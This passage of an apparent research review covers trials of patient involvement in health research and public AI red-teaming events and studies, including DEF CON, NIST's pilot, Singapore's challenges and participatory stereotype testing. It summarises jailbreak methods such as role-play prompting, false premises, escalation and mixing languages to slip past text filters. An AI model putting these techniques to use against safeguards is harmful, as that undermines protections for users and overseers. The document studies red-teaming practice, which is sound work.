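A 2006 study by Guarino and colleagues, included in Crocker's analysis, is a particularly clean test. It took place within a trial of exercise and talking therapy for American veterans of the Gulf War who had fatigue, pain or trouble thinking. A focus group of veterans reviewed and edited the information sheet that people read before consenting. Some of the 2,793 people invited received this version, and the others received the researchers' original. The two groups did not differ significantly in how many people joined the trial or how many stayed in it.

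In most of the other randomised studies, the researchers also made another change, such as adding a video or hiring a graphic designer. Guarino's team changed only what the veterans had edited, and Crocker and colleagues rated the study at low risk of bias. But the main purpose of the editing was to help people understand the trial, and someone who understands a trial better may have good reason to decline.

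Hughes-Morley, Hann and colleagues (2016), in *The impact of advertising patient and public involvement on trial recruitment*, tested whether telling people that patients have been involved in a trial improves recruitment. They worked with a British mental health trial that had won a prize for involving carers. At a workshop, ten users of mental health services, two carers and other patients and professionals designed a leaflet in which patients and carers described their part in the trial. The researchers then randomised 34 mental health teams to include or omit the leaflet when inviting people to join, and the teams invited 8,182 people in total.

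Of those who received the leaflet, 4% joined, compared with 5.3% of the others. After adjustment for differences between the teams, the odds ratio was 0.75 (confidence interval 0.53 to 1.07). The leaflet may have made no difference or put some people off, but a large benefit is very unlikely. In an earlier survey, 44% of the British public had said they would be more likely to join a trial if patients had advised on its design, but these answers about a hypothetical trial poorly predicted how people responded to a real invitation.

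The workshop's members had backed the leaflet, so this also tested a prediction that patients and researchers shared. Hughes-Morley and colleagues suggest that some people may not have read the leaflet, and that the stigma of mental illness may have made others wary of a trial that patients had helped to run. People involved in other trials said the people in the photographs did not look like them. Patients and carers had helped to shape the trial that both groups were invited to join, so the result does not show that involvement itself was useless.

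In *Can patient involvement improve patient safety?*, Lawton, O'Hara and colleagues (2017) tracked what happened to patients' information further than any other researchers. On 33 wards in five British hospitals, patients completed a questionnaire about safety and could report incidents. On 17 of the wards, chosen at random, staff met twice in a year to discuss the feedback and plan improvements. The other 16 wards received their patients' feedback only at the end.

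Of the patients approached, 86% gave feedback. But Lawton and colleagues found no significant effect after six or 12 months on either the harm that wards recorded or patients' own ratings of safety. Many wards had trouble getting staff from different professions into the same meeting, or did not carry out their plans. Only four of the 17 wards completed at least three-quarters of the programme. Those that completed the most also improved the most, but a well-run ward would probably be better at both completing the programme and improving safety.

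The main measure of harm may also have been too crude. On one day each month, staff counted pressure sores, blood clots, falls, and urinary infections caused by catheters. At the start, an average of 97.0% of patients on the 17 wards had no new harm of these kinds. Preventing a fifth of the new harms would have raised that average only to 97.6%, while individual wards ranged from 88.7% to 100%. Staff could also have fixed a real problem that a patient reported, such as nurses and doctors giving contradictory instructions, without any visible change in the number of falls.

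### What separates the positive results from the others

| Study | What patients contributed to | What researchers measured | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boivin and colleagues | Choice among 37 indicators | Agreement with professionals | Large increase |
| Armstrong and colleagues | Questions for a guideline | The questions | Mostly similar, with new outcomes on decline |
| Guarino and colleagues | Wording of an information sheet | Whether people joined and stayed | None detected |
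| Hughes-Morley and colleagues | A leaflet about involvement | Whether people joined | None detected |
| Lawton and colleagues | Feedback to ward staff | Recorded harm and patients' ratings | None detected |

The clearest difference is in how soon the researchers measured the result. In the two studies with positive results, they looked at what a group wrote or chose while patients were in the room. In the others, they looked at what different people did afterwards, and by then many other things could have got in the way. Suppose that patients' reports reveal a danger that staff could fix on 60% of wards, that staff make a good plan on half of those wards, and that they carry out half of the plans. The share of wards that become safer is

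0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 15%.

Averaged over all the wards, the improvement would be hard to see, even though the patients had been right on most of them.

Patients also had more power in the studies with positive results, where they sat with the people making the decision while it was still open. In the other studies, the veterans and the people who designed the mental health leaflet worked on documents for trials that researchers had already planned, and the hospital patients had no part in deciding what the staff would do. This fits Wynne and Jasanoff's argument for involving the public early.

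However, the studies differ in both respects at once, so they can't show which one matters. Involving patients early may change only the documents. Boivin and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know whether the new priorities changed care. A trial that involved patients in choosing the requirements and then measured the effects on people's health would be much more informative than another trial of a leaflet.

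### How researchers usually judge involvement

Few researchers compare panels with and without patients. In *Data Sources and Analytic Approaches*, Miklaucic, Borkhoff and colleagues (2026) examined a random sample of 100 studies that reported on the effects of involving patients, families or the public in research on children's health. In 69 of them, the only evidence was the researchers' own notes, observations and reflections. In the other 31, researchers collected separate evidence through interviews, focus groups or surveys. Only 25 studies included a formal analysis of their evidence, and just three of those included any quantitative analysis.

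Even so, 67 of the 100 studies reported an effect on the research, most often that it became more useful or relevant. Miklaucic and colleagues warn of confirmation bias, since researchers who choose to work with patients usually believe in doing so and may notice mainly what supports that belief. A formal analysis of only interviews with people who took part doesn't remove this problem, because they can't know what would have happened without them. The sample also came from published reviews on this subject, so studies that mention involvement only in passing have probably examined its effects even less carefully.

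The problem extends beyond research on children. In *Evaluating Process and Outcomes of Public Involvement*, Wearn, Brennan‐Tovey and colleagues (2025) searched for evaluations of public involvement in British applied health and social care research from 2006 to 2024, excluding clinical research such as drug trials. They found 19 studies of the involvement process and none designed specifically to evaluate its outcomes, although 12 included participants' or researchers' opinions about the outcomes.

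Researchers who say that a parent corrected a confusing question are probably right, and nobody needs a randomised trial to establish it. But we can't calculate unique yield or precision from such reports, because they seldom record what the professionals already knew or which of the patients' suggestions were wrong.

Interviews are better at revealing how involvement can harm the people who take part. In the studies that Wearn and colleagues reviewed, members of the public described researchers' negative attitudes towards them and the emotional burden of the work. Some were frustrated or disappointed, and some felt more marginalised than before.

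## Records of public AI red-teaming events

Unlike most researchers who involve patients, organisers of public AI red-teaming events count the findings they reject as well as those they accept, because most of the events are contests in which findings earn points. Red-teaming means trying to make a system behave badly to find its faults before others do. AI companies mostly use their own staff and hired specialists for this, but since 2023 several organisations have invited much larger groups to try.

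### How an event works

Organisers recruit participants and persuade companies to provide access to their models, often with the models' names hidden. They set tasks, such as getting a model to state false information about the law. A participant chats with a model and submits any conversation that seems to complete a task. Graders compare the conversation with a written description of the task and accept or reject it. Afterwards, the organisers analyse the results and may report them to developers, governments or the public.

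The event that made public AI red-teaming famous took place in August 2023 at DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas. According to *Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security*, contestants had 50 minutes to attempt 21 tasks, chosen from a *Jeopardy!*-style board. Seven judges graded the submissions.

### The grading list is a specification

The descriptions that graders use are written requirements, so they can be wrong or incomplete. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) treats them as requirements in its *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024), where a "test packet" describes unsafe behaviour for a particular task and stands in for the specification of a model's guardrails, the limits on what it may tell a user.

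One DEF CON task asked contestants to make a model produce false and defamatory information about someone with a Wikipedia page, so that judges could check the facts. This was a sensible rule for seven judges with thousands of submissions, but it meant that contestants could earn points for making a model invent a criminal record for a senator and not for a schoolteacher without a page. A contestant might have entered the schoolteacher's case under another task, which accepted any harmful response.

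An accepted submission shows an implementation fault, because the model did something the list forbids. If the list omits a harm, the omission is a specification failure, and a tester who finds that harm will probably score nothing. The share of submissions that graders accept therefore measures precision only against the list. A low share may mean that the testers were careless or that the list was too short.

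The same problem affects the collections of test prompts that developers reuse across models. In *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who design and evaluate such collections. The researchers warn that if a collection omits the concerns of young people or migrants, harms to those groups may go unexamined.

### The crowd at DEF CON

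*Generative Red Team Challenge*, the organisers' summary, reports 2,244 participants, 17,469 conversations and 6,384 submissions, of which graders accepted 2,702. These counts give an acceptance rate of 42%, but the summary gives 45.39%, which would be correct if about 430 submissions were never graded. ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses. Here's What They Found* reports success rates of 76% for faulty mathematics, 61% for false geography and 45% for false legal information.

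Contestants devoted 31% of their conversations to three of the 21 tasks: getting the model to reveal a hidden credit card number, make mistakes in mathematics, and grant a user administrator rights on an imaginary company's network. They devoted 5% to the three least popular: getting it to give false information about citizens' rights, treat minority groups inconsistently, and behave harmfully in languages other than English. Difficult tasks may need more conversations, so the counts don't exactly measure interest. But these three neglected tasks are probably where experience of being treated differently, or of using a chatbot in another language, would have helped most.

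Business Wire's *Generative Red Team Challenge Opens Next Friday at DEF CON 31* said the organisers expected community college students and people from organisations usually left out of the early stages of technology. One organiser, the non-profit SeedAI, flew in 220 students from 18 states, about a tenth of the participants. Most of the others were presumably at the convention already. The summary does not separate the students' results from everyone else's, so it can't show whether the students found different faults.

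### Attackers, ordinary users and prepared questions

In autumn 2024, NIST ran a pilot that came closer to a comparison. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) reports that any adult living in the United States could join the red-teaming part and that 457 people enrolled. The organisers specifically invited AI researchers, security professionals, lawyers and policymakers, among others. Enrolment can overstate participation. HackerOne's *Inside the AI Red Teaming CTF* counted 504 registrations but only 217 active players for a technical contest in 2025.

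In their report on the pilot, Amironesei, Godil and colleagues say that five organisations submitted seven applications. Some provided information about television series without giving away the plot, while others planned meals or journeys. Plot spoilers stood in for private or dangerous information, which made the test safe to run but meant that no one had been harmed by that kind of failure before. People with coeliac disease would have had relevant experience of unsafe meal plans, but the organisers did not select anyone on that basis.

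NIST tested applications with prepared questions, with red-teamers who tried to make them fail, and with ordinary users. Annotators then scored the conversations. NIST (2025) gives example scores for three applications, on a scale where 10 is the highest risk. Annotators scored some items only for human testers, so the fairest comparison is the average of the five items they scored in all three tests.

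| Application | Prepared questions | Red-teamers | Ordinary users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planner | 0.7 | 3.0 | 2.1 |
| Television guide | 2.3 | 3.7 | 2.9 |
| Meal planner | 6.3 | 3.4 | 2.8 |

Red-teamers exposed more risk in the travel planner and television guide than the prepared questions did. For the meal planner, eight prepared questions, including ones about a nut allergy and coeliac disease, exposed more risk than the red-teamers did. NIST's staff had evidently thought of the people most likely to be harmed. But these results are average scores, not lists of faults, so they don't show whether either group of people found something the questions missed.

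The number of violations is also uncertain. Across all three kinds of test, annotators judged that an application had broken its guardrails in 185 cases and had not in 445, and they could not tell in 111. In a smaller set of judgements that NIST calls calibrated, they found violations in 49 of 267 cases, or 18%, compared with 29% of the decided cases in the larger set. The totals do not separate the red-teamers' conversations from the rest.

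NIST did let red-teamers report harms that were not on the list. In a questionnaire, it asked them whether they had produced generally harmful results outside the scenario and, if so, what kind. These answers would be the pilot's best evidence on specification failures, but the example scores use only two other answers from the questionnaire.

### An unpublished verdict on a risk list

High scorers in the pilot could go on to an exercise at CAMLIS, a conference on machine learning in information security, in October 2024. Its organisers chose the team from the pilot's top 30 and divided it in two. Kennedy and colleagues write that the exercise aimed to attack products from four companies under six categories of risk and to judge how useful NIST's list of generative AI risks was for such work.

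This was a rare opportunity for testers to review the grading list itself, but the organisers had picked people who scored well against an earlier list. Someone who spent the pilot finding harms that NIST had not thought of would have had little chance of a place.

The teams found 139 new ways around the systems' safeguards, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*. The systems included Meta's Llama model and a program that generates video avatars, and company representatives attended the event. The full report never came out, reportedly for political reasons, so outsiders cannot check the findings or read the team's assessment of the risk list.

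### Caste, appearance and age in Singapore

In November 2024, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) brought together 54 people from nine Asian countries to test four models for cultural bias, in English and their countries' languages. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025) describes them as experts in fields such as linguistics, sociology and cultural studies, and says most were not AI experts. The Japanese team may have been an exception, because its members came from two universities, a language-model research centre, Japan's AI Safety Institute and a deep learning association (University of Tokyo, 2024).

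Most participants were therefore neither technical volunteers nor strictly an affected lay group. They had lived with the stereotypes they were testing for, but linguists can know a lot about prejudice against a group without belonging to it.

Before the event, the participants discussed the organisers' list of nine kinds of bias, which was based partly on an American benchmark. The Indian team asked to add caste and ranked it as their country's most important category. The South Koreans added physical appearance, which the American benchmark included but the organisers' list did not. The Vietnamese team pointed out that age bias in their country tends to work against the young, because older people get more respect.

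IMDA put these concerns into an extra category for country-specific problems, where participants could also submit others. Graders accepted 127 findings in it, or 9.5% of the total. Most of these would otherwise have had no obvious place on the list. Caste is a well-known subject, so its omission shows that the organisers started from the wrong country's list, not that experts everywhere had overlooked it.

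| | English | Regional languages |
|---|---|---|
| Submissions | 829 | 1,380 |
| Accepted | 408 (49%) | 927 (67%) |
| Accepted in the extra category | 35 of 79 (44%) | 92 of 119 (77%) |
| Graders | Staff linked to IMDA | One annotator for each country |

IMDA suggests that safeguards may work less well outside English, but cautions that the testers' language skills and other factors affected the result. The graders may also have affected it, since a local annotator may recognise an insult that an outsider would miss, or may have been more lenient. The percentages don't show how often the models failed, because they are shares of submissions, and testers don't submit conversations in which the model behaved well.

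One finding shows both the value of local knowledge and the difficulty of grading. In a story about three Singaporean prisoners, a model gave the gambler a Chinese name, the drunkard an Indian name and the drug user a Malay name. A reader from elsewhere might notice nothing, but participants had already listed the stereotype of Indians as heavy drinkers. However, three names can be matched to three offences in

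3 × 2 × 1 = 6

ways, so a model that assigned them at random would produce this pairing in one story out of six. To distinguish bias from chance, someone would have to generate many such stories and count. IMDA notes a similar problem with questions that force a model to choose between two groups, since it may just pick whichever comes first.

In December, 308 people from seven countries took part online. They made 3,104 submissions, of which graders accepted 1,887, almost the same proportion as at the event in Singapore. This larger group may have been more like the general public, but IMDA does not describe its members and based its quantitative analysis on the smaller Singapore event.

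### Easier scoring, narrower lists

Later contests have relied more on results that are easy to verify. Singapore held a second challenge in January 2026, with more than 80 invited participants from 14 countries. Each application contained a hidden piece of text called a flag, and participants scored points only by extracting it. This scoring method avoids disputes over whether a response is harmful, but it would not have penalized an application for insulting its user's religion.

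IMDA's *Challenge Report* (2026) gives the share of attempts that succeeded, which is more informative than the share of submissions accepted in 2024. Applications in regional languages were weaker than the English versions against three of the four kinds of attack IMDA tracked, but stronger against the fourth. In GovInsider's *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk*, an IMDA official warned that safeguards that seem strong in English "can quietly fail" in other languages. The teams included AI researchers, security specialists, linguists and sociologists working on the same tasks, so IMDA could have compared findings by participants' training, but it reported success rates by language instead.

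The UK AI Security Institute and the security company Gray Swan ran a far larger contest in March and April 2025. Contestants competed for $171,800 in prizes by trying to make 22 models produce 44 specified harmful behaviours. Gray Swan (2025) counted 1.8 million attempts, of which 62,000, or about 3.4%, succeeded. The large number of attempts provides good evidence of how well the models resist determined attackers, but the contest gave people little reason to look for harmful behaviours that weren't on the list.

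### What happened to the findings

| Event | Comparison with expert testing of the same systems | Recorded result |
|---|---|---|
| DEF CON 2023 | None reported | Organisers shared data with the White House and a congressional group |
| NIST pilot | Prepared questions, but no comparison of individual faults | A planning manual for similar evaluations |
| CAMLIS 2024 | None published | None published |
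| Singapore 2024 | None; prompts also differed between models | Changes to the list of biases; plans for a benchmark |
| Singapore 2026 | None by type of training | Advice to add safeguards for regional languages |

Crouse (2023) reported in *DEF CON Generative AI Hacking Challenge Explored Cutting Edge of Security Vulnerabilities* where the DEF CON data went. NIST published its planning manual in September 2026. None of these records identifies a model that a developer changed because of a participant's finding. Companies may well have fixed faults without announcing it, especially where their staff had watched the testing, but outsiders can't tell how many faults they fixed or how many they already knew about.

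We also can't calculate how many faults only the public found, because we have no separate lists of the faults experts found in the same models. The 2,702 accepted submissions at DEF CON may include hundreds of faults that the companies' own testers had missed, or none. Many submissions probably described the same fault, and the summary does not give the number of distinct faults.

### Are public events for show?

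Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), examined six red-teaming exercises, including the one at DEF CON. They found no agreed standard for what organisers should disclose, and specific examples of harmful behaviour had been published for only half of the exercises. Crowds with limited time tended to concentrate on risks that were easy to demonstrate, which could leave harder ones untested. The popularity of faulty mathematics at DEF CON fits this criticism. Feffer and colleagues consider red-teaming useful, but argue that presenting it as a remedy for every risk verges on "security theater".

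Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues interviewed 26 people and observed three public events for the research institute Data & Society's *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025). Their main objection is that organisers ask the public to test systems that companies have already built, rather than to help shape systems still in development. They do see value in teaching people how generative AI fails, which an event can do without finding anything new. In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025), Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta add that red-teaming becomes "performative" unless an organisation tracks the problems, fixes them and checks the fixes.

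Kennedy and colleagues, several of whom helped organise the events, reply that companies' own teams are often too similar to one another and favour the developer's categories of harm over those that users might choose. A large public group can contribute knowledge of local values and customs. Public events also help small companies that cannot afford their own red teams. In GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*, the NIST official Mark Przybocki argued that human testers can reveal effects "that are not known ahead of time".

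*Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) gives some independent support to the organisers' view of in-house testing. The researchers interviewed 17 people involved in red-teaming in China and found that subtler risks to vulnerable users often went unnoticed until after a product's release. This shows that internal teams miss some risks, but not that a contest would catch them. To discover unexpected harms, organisers have to record and reward them, and most of the scoring systems did neither.

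The changes to Singapore's list show that, as the organisers claim, people from outside the AI companies identified harms that the original list had omitted. But they did so in two days of online workshops, before they had tested any of the models and while the list could still be changed. The changes therefore also support Singh and colleagues, who recommend this kind of early involvement.

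## Studies that match AI testers to the people harmed

Published results from public red-teaming events rarely show whether the people who found a failure belonged to the group it would harm. Some researchers have instead chosen testers because they belong to such a group. STAR, an early example of this method from Google DeepMind, also used outsiders as a control group.

### Raters from the targeted group

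In *STAR*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) asked 225 people living in the United States to make an unnamed chatbot break its safety rules. A program wrote separate instructions for each of the 8,360 conversations, specifying which rule to attack, how hard to push and what kind of user to imitate. If the rule concerned hate speech or discriminatory stereotypes, the instructions also named a target group, defined by race, gender or both. The plan was for half the attacks on each group to come from its own members and half from outsiders.

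Two other people then read each conversation, rated on a four-point scale whether the chatbot had broken the rule, and explained why. Raters normally belonged to the targeted group, but the researchers also collected ratings from people outside it to measure the effect of matching raters to the group.

| Share of conversations rated as breaking the rule | Members of the group | Outsiders | P-value |
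|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 50% | 41% | below 0.01 |
| Stereotypes | 44% | 41% | 0.37 |
| Both rules together | 45% | 39% | 0.01 |

The paper's text gives the outsiders' combined rate as 30%, but its tables give 38% or 39%. Even 39% is lower than the outsiders' rate for either rule alone, which is impossible for an average of the two. The separate rates are therefore safer to use, and they show a clear difference only for hate speech.

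If two ratings were at least two steps apart, a third person read the conversation and both explanations and gave another rating. The researchers kept all three ratings. The third rater usually weighed both arguments instead of picking a side. Raters still disagreed a good deal, with a reliability score of 0.50 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Some disputes were about what the rule meant, such as whether a fictional story containing stereotypes promoted them. Reading the conversation more carefully won't settle that if the rule doesn't cover fiction, so these disagreements exposed a gap in the written rules.

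Members of a group were no better than outsiders at making the chatbot fail. They got it to break the assigned rule in 26% of conversations, compared with 29% for outsiders, and to break any rule in 41%, compared with 35%. Neither difference was statistically significant. But the instructions named the rule and the group, which left members little chance to think of a harm that nobody else had considered.

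The rules also directed testers away from much of what ordinary users complain about. Weidinger and colleagues sorted samples of conversations by subject, including some that users of another chatbot service had flagged as bad. About 30% of the flagged conversations were about advice and recommendations, compared with about 1% of STAR's. This difference is not a flaw in STAR's results, because STAR was designed to study particular harms.

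### Noticing more or judging more strictly

Members of the harmed group may rate a conversation as more harmful than outsiders do because they recognise an insult that outsiders miss. They may also notice the same things as outsiders but judge them more strictly, in which case they have not found a new fault. STAR's figures for hate speech fit both explanations.

| Invented raters | Hateful ones flagged | Harmless ones flagged | Total flagged | d′ |
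|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders | 60% | 20% | 40 | 1.1 |
| Members who are only stricter | 71% | 29% | 50 | 1.1 |
| Members who recognise more | 80% | 20% | 50 | 1.7 |

The last column is a standard measure of how well someone can tell two kinds of thing apart:

d′ = z(share of hateful ones flagged) − z(share of harmless ones flagged),

where z converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. If members are only stricter, outsiders could get the same results by lowering their own threshold. If members recognise more, outsiders could not, because a lower threshold would also make them flag more harmless conversations.

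To separate the two explanations, researchers need conversations that they can classify as harmful or harmless without asking either group. They could mix coded insults that have a documented history of use with harmless conversations that look similar. Members and outsiders would then rate all of them without knowing which were which.

An easier test is to show outsiders a group member's explanation of a rating. An outsider who replies "I didn't know that phrase was an insult" and changes their rating has learned a fact, while one who understands the explanation and still disagrees has a different threshold. STAR's arbitrators read other people's explanations, but the researchers matched arbitrators to the targeted group too, so STAR could not show whether members' reasons would persuade outsiders.

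None of the studies described here used either design. STAR collected some of the necessary data, since both group members and outsiders rated 17% of the conversations about groups, but the paper compares only how many conversations each set of raters flagged, not which ones. The raters' written explanations suggest that the two sets differed in more than strictness. Members more often objected to indirect references and "positive" stereotypes, while outsiders more often objected when the chatbot failed to challenge a user's prejudice. If members were merely stricter, they should have objected more often to all of these. However, this evidence comes from reading a sample of conversations, and the paper gives no counts.

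A difference in threshold can still matter, because the reactions of the people a rule protects are evidence about whether the rule sets the right threshold. But a company needs a proper sample to measure those reactions, as it would for other preferences, whereas one person is enough to point out an insult that nobody else recognised.

### Harms without a box on the form

*Going PLACES* (Rastogi, Bhutani and colleagues, 2026) gave testers more freedom to report harms that the researchers had not listed. The researchers worked with universities in Ghana, Nigeria and the Indian states of Karnataka and Punjab. Students typed descriptions into a program that showed them pictures from up to seven image models, and submitted any picture they considered harmful. On a form, they classified the harm as violence, sexual content, stereotyping, hate or something else. The students made 26,139 submissions,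 which university staff checked.

The comments from students who chose "other" revealed several kinds of harm that the form and common safety categories lacked.

| Missing category | What the student asked for | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| Religious norms | Indian people entering a temple in sandals | It violates the temple's purity |
| Local laws | Keeping peacocks as pets in India | It is illegal |
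| Local customs | Indian children greeting their elders with respect | The child shook hands instead of touching the elder's feet |
| Taboos | An African man waving | He used his left hand, which people in the student's community frown on |

The peacock and temple pictures showed what the students had requested, and a film-maker or a teacher might have a good reason to want them. Refusing such requests would impose one community's rules on everyone. The handshake and the left-handed wave are better evidence of a fault, because the models produced these unsuitable gestures without being asked for them. Rastogi and colleagues leave open how a model should respond when local norms conflict with a general safety policy.

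Other errors did not depend on norms. A student in Ghana asked the model for an image of a surgeon from the Ewe, a West African people, performing heart surgery. The model drew a white man operating on a sheep. Anyone who knows what "Ewe" means can see the error, but a tester who had never heard of the Ewe would have had no reason to try that prompt.

The researchers compared the students' work with an earlier online contest that used the same form, in which an estimated 57% of participants came from North America. The online participants referred to a specific culture more often, in 74% of their descriptions compared with the students' 58%. Their references were more often to art, while the students wrote more about food, places, rituals and social life. The students had also attended workshops and received regular feedback that encouraged them to use their own experience, so the comparison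 can't show how much of the difference came from where they lived. The students were also younger and better educated than most people in their regions.

The result for mixed-language text depends much less on anyone's threshold. Students often mixed English with local languages, so the researchers checked how two text filters, ShieldGemma and Perspective API, treated each mixed description and its English translation. ShieldGemma passed about 39% of the mixed descriptions whose translations it had flagged as unsafe. The figure for Perspective API was about 25%. Testers who wrote only in English would not have found this weakness.

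However, the filters also wrongly flagged some descriptions that mixed languages. For example, one filter flagged a description of a man holding a rope when the word for rope was not in English. Perspective API passed 5.3% of all the descriptions only in their mixed-language form and flagged 5.0% only in that form. Mixing languages therefore made Perspective API much less consistent but hardly more lenient overall.

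### Multiplying human tests by machine

In *From Seed to Harvest*, Quaye, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) used language models to write variations of human-written tests, because people can write only so many. The team, which included researchers from Harvard and Google DeepMind, took 1,000 descriptions from the same online contest and identified seven strategies its participants had used, such as ambiguous wording or naming a different country. Four language models then wrote variations using each strategy, and the researchers kept 28 for each description. The models refused some requests, so this produced 27,650 new tests rather than 28,000.

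The number of places mentioned rose from 58 to 535, and the new tests produced harmful images about as often as the originals. A later version of the work, *Bridging the Scale Gap* (Quaye, Parrish and colleagues, 2026), reported that the method increased geographic and demographic coverage about 20-fold on average across three collections of tests.

This is a quick way to find out how widely a known fault occurs. If one person discovers that a model draws Diwali as a different festival, a machine can test hundreds of other festivals. But in the 2025 study, harmful images were identified by automated classifiers designed to detect things like nudity. Such a classifier would not flag an image of a child shaking an elder's hand. Testing more places this way therefore doesn't necessarily catch more of the harms that people there would notice.

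Members of a group could also correct false alarms. Quaye and colleagues cite the prompt "Friday Prayers" as an example of bias because the model showed only Muslims. Many Muslims would probably consider the picture accurate, since the phrase usually refers to their weekly prayer.

### Probing stereotypes about oneself

*Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026) examines a stereotype that few people outside South Korea would think to test for. *Jibangdae* is a derogatory Korean word for universities outside the Seoul area, whose graduates face discrimination in hiring, dating and marriage. The researchers recruited 20 students and graduates of these universities and gave each of them 45 minutes to make a chatbot of their choice, usually ChatGPT, express the stereotype.

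The participants made 82 attempts. They judged 52 successful and 16 unsuccessful, and could not decide about the other 14. Their most common strategy was to ask the chatbot to play a prejudiced character. They also presented the prejudice as true and invited the chatbot to agree, invented a respectable reason for the request, or pushed for harsher language as the conversation continued. Many drew on their own experience. One participant, a private tutor, had heard that parents in a certain area wanted only tutors from prestigious universities, and built a scenario around such a parent.

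A chatbot's insults while playing a bigot are weak evidence of how it treats ordinary users. The failures that participants did not directly request are more informative. Participants identified 17 cases in which the chatbot added a prejudice they had not supplied, such as a comment that the tutor looked shabby. In 27 cases it described discrimination as a fact of life without criticising it. Participants also objected when it treated discrimination as something individuals should overcome through their own efforts. A rule against endorsing stereotypes might well permit that advice, so the advice is the study's most likely specification failure.

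Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they had no comparison group. Graduates of universities in Seoul might have found just as many failures given the same 45 minutes and list of suggested strategies. Participants also judged their own success, so those with a low threshold for success would have appeared to be better testers. The study shows how people can turn experience of discrimination into tests, but it can't show that they find failures that others would miss.

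### The cost to testers

*Jibangdae* graduates had to produce insults about themselves and then read them. They completed psychological questionnaires before and after the task.

| Measure | Change after the task | Effect size (Cohen's d) |
|---|---|---|
| Distress | Rose | 1.08 |
| Negative emotions | Rose | 1.00 |
| Awareness of stigma | Rose | 0.71 |
| Esteem for their own group | Fell | 0.47 |
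| Personal self-esteem | No significant change | |
| Positive emotions | No significant change | |

The effect size here is the average change divided by the standard deviation of the changes. Researchers usually call anything above 0.8 large. Five of the 20 participants had reactions that worried the researchers, including a pounding heart and shame. One said of the chatbot's replies, "it feels like the whole world is speaking to me".

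In interviews, participants also said they felt proud of their skill, believed they were protecting others like them, and had become more sceptical of what chatbots told them. Fourteen said the session was too short. But people who have just done something difficult for a good cause tend to look for value in it, and the questionnaires showed no matching rise in self-esteem or positive emotions.

Without a comparison group, the study can't show how much of the distress came from being the target, since reading abuse for 45 minutes might upset anyone. Researchers could separate the effect of being targeted from the effect of reading abuse by randomly assigning graduates of both regional and Seoul universities to work on either this stereotype or an unrelated one. They would also need to follow participants for longer, as nobody knows how long the distress lasted. Testers could be harmed more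 in practice, because the study excluded seven applicants who showed signs of trauma.

There is still little evidence on this question. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) noted a lack of empirical research on the psychological effects of the work. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) treats testers' mental health as a matter of workplace safety, because testers have to play malicious people repeatedly and read the model's output. In the image study, the organisers paid for a counsellor in Punjab, and about 39% of the students there used the service. Some may have gone to discuss other problems, but organisers who offer no counselling would not find out whether testers need it.

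STAR's results suggest one way to reduce the burden. If outsiders can make a chatbot fail as often as members can, outsiders could do most of the provoking, while members describe the prejudice in advance and rate a small sample of replies. This would work less well for prejudices that outsiders don't understand. Kim and colleagues also recommend giving testers credit for good replies. Their participants could succeed only by getting the chatbot to insult them, and some had felt relieved when it refused.

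### Turning a complaint into a repair

Even a correct finding is of little use if developers can't tell what to change. *WeAudit* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a system built to help ordinary users investigate image models and write reports that developers can act on. The system shows users the results of two requests side by side, along with what others have found, and asks them to explain who might be harmed and how. Other users can then discuss and check the report.

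Comparing results helps people move from noticing a problem to diagnosing it. In an early trial, one user asked for a picture of an African man and his car, suspected bias in the result, and then repeated the request with the man in the United States and in Africa. If only the location changes and the car gets worse, a developer has something specific to investigate. The trial's 11 users found more to say about places they had lived and activities they knew, but most did not think to draw on their own lives without encouragement.

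Deng and colleagues then had 45 people use the system for three weeks and showed the reports to ten people who worked on generative AI in industry. These practitioners found the reports useful and could imagine adopting the system. That is encouraging, but a model corrected because of a report would be stronger evidence.

Users may also want something that developers would not think to build. For *Whose Knowledge Counts?*, Zhao, Cha and colleagues (2026) held four workshops with 22 teachers at two public elementary schools in Hawaii, where the state requires schools to teach Hawaiian language and culture. Like many users, the teachers wanted AI tools to identify their sources. They also wanted to trace the genealogy of the knowledge, meaning how it had passed from one source to another, because this is central to Hawaiian practice. A tool that only linked to a web page would meet an ordinary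 requirement to cite sources but would not give the teachers what they needed.

Some of the teachers' objections were to examples the researchers had brought, such as a maths problem about picking pineapples, a fruit associated with the colonisation of Hawaii. The complaints the teachers brought themselves are stronger evidence that they had noticed a problem. One teacher had used ChatGPT to organise traditional stories and found that it had confused the story of the demigod Maui finding the islands with the story of him capturing the sun, an error that anyone who knows the stories can confirm.

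Teachers also pointed out a failure unrelated to AI. Standardised tests mentioned basements and snow days, which their pupils had never encountered. A child may understand the maths but still get such a question wrong, so the test partly measures familiarity with mainland life.

Some chatbot harms may affect people other than the user. In *Red teaming with faith leaders*, Lutz and Weyl (2026) invited 11 Christian, Jewish and Muslim leaders to test ChatGPT-5. Microsoft describes them as care and crisis workers in the Seattle area. Companies have begun to consult mental health professionals about such risks, but many people in a crisis turn to a religious leader instead. The leaders identified harms to communities as well as to individuals. For example, a chatbot might comfort a grieving person so well that they stop seeing the people who would have looked after them. A safety test that rates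 only whether each reply helps the user would count those replies as successes.

Faith leaders are trained professionals and spoke partly for their congregations, so they are not a typical lay group. Giving the same scenarios to mental health professionals and to members of the congregations would show which of these harms only the leaders notice.

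## Failures reported by people subject to automated decisions

The testers in these studies chose to spend an hour or a few weeks looking for faults. People whose home care or benefits depend on an automated decision usually discover a fault because it has harmed them. Their complaints show how a rule works in real life.

### Care hours in Arkansas

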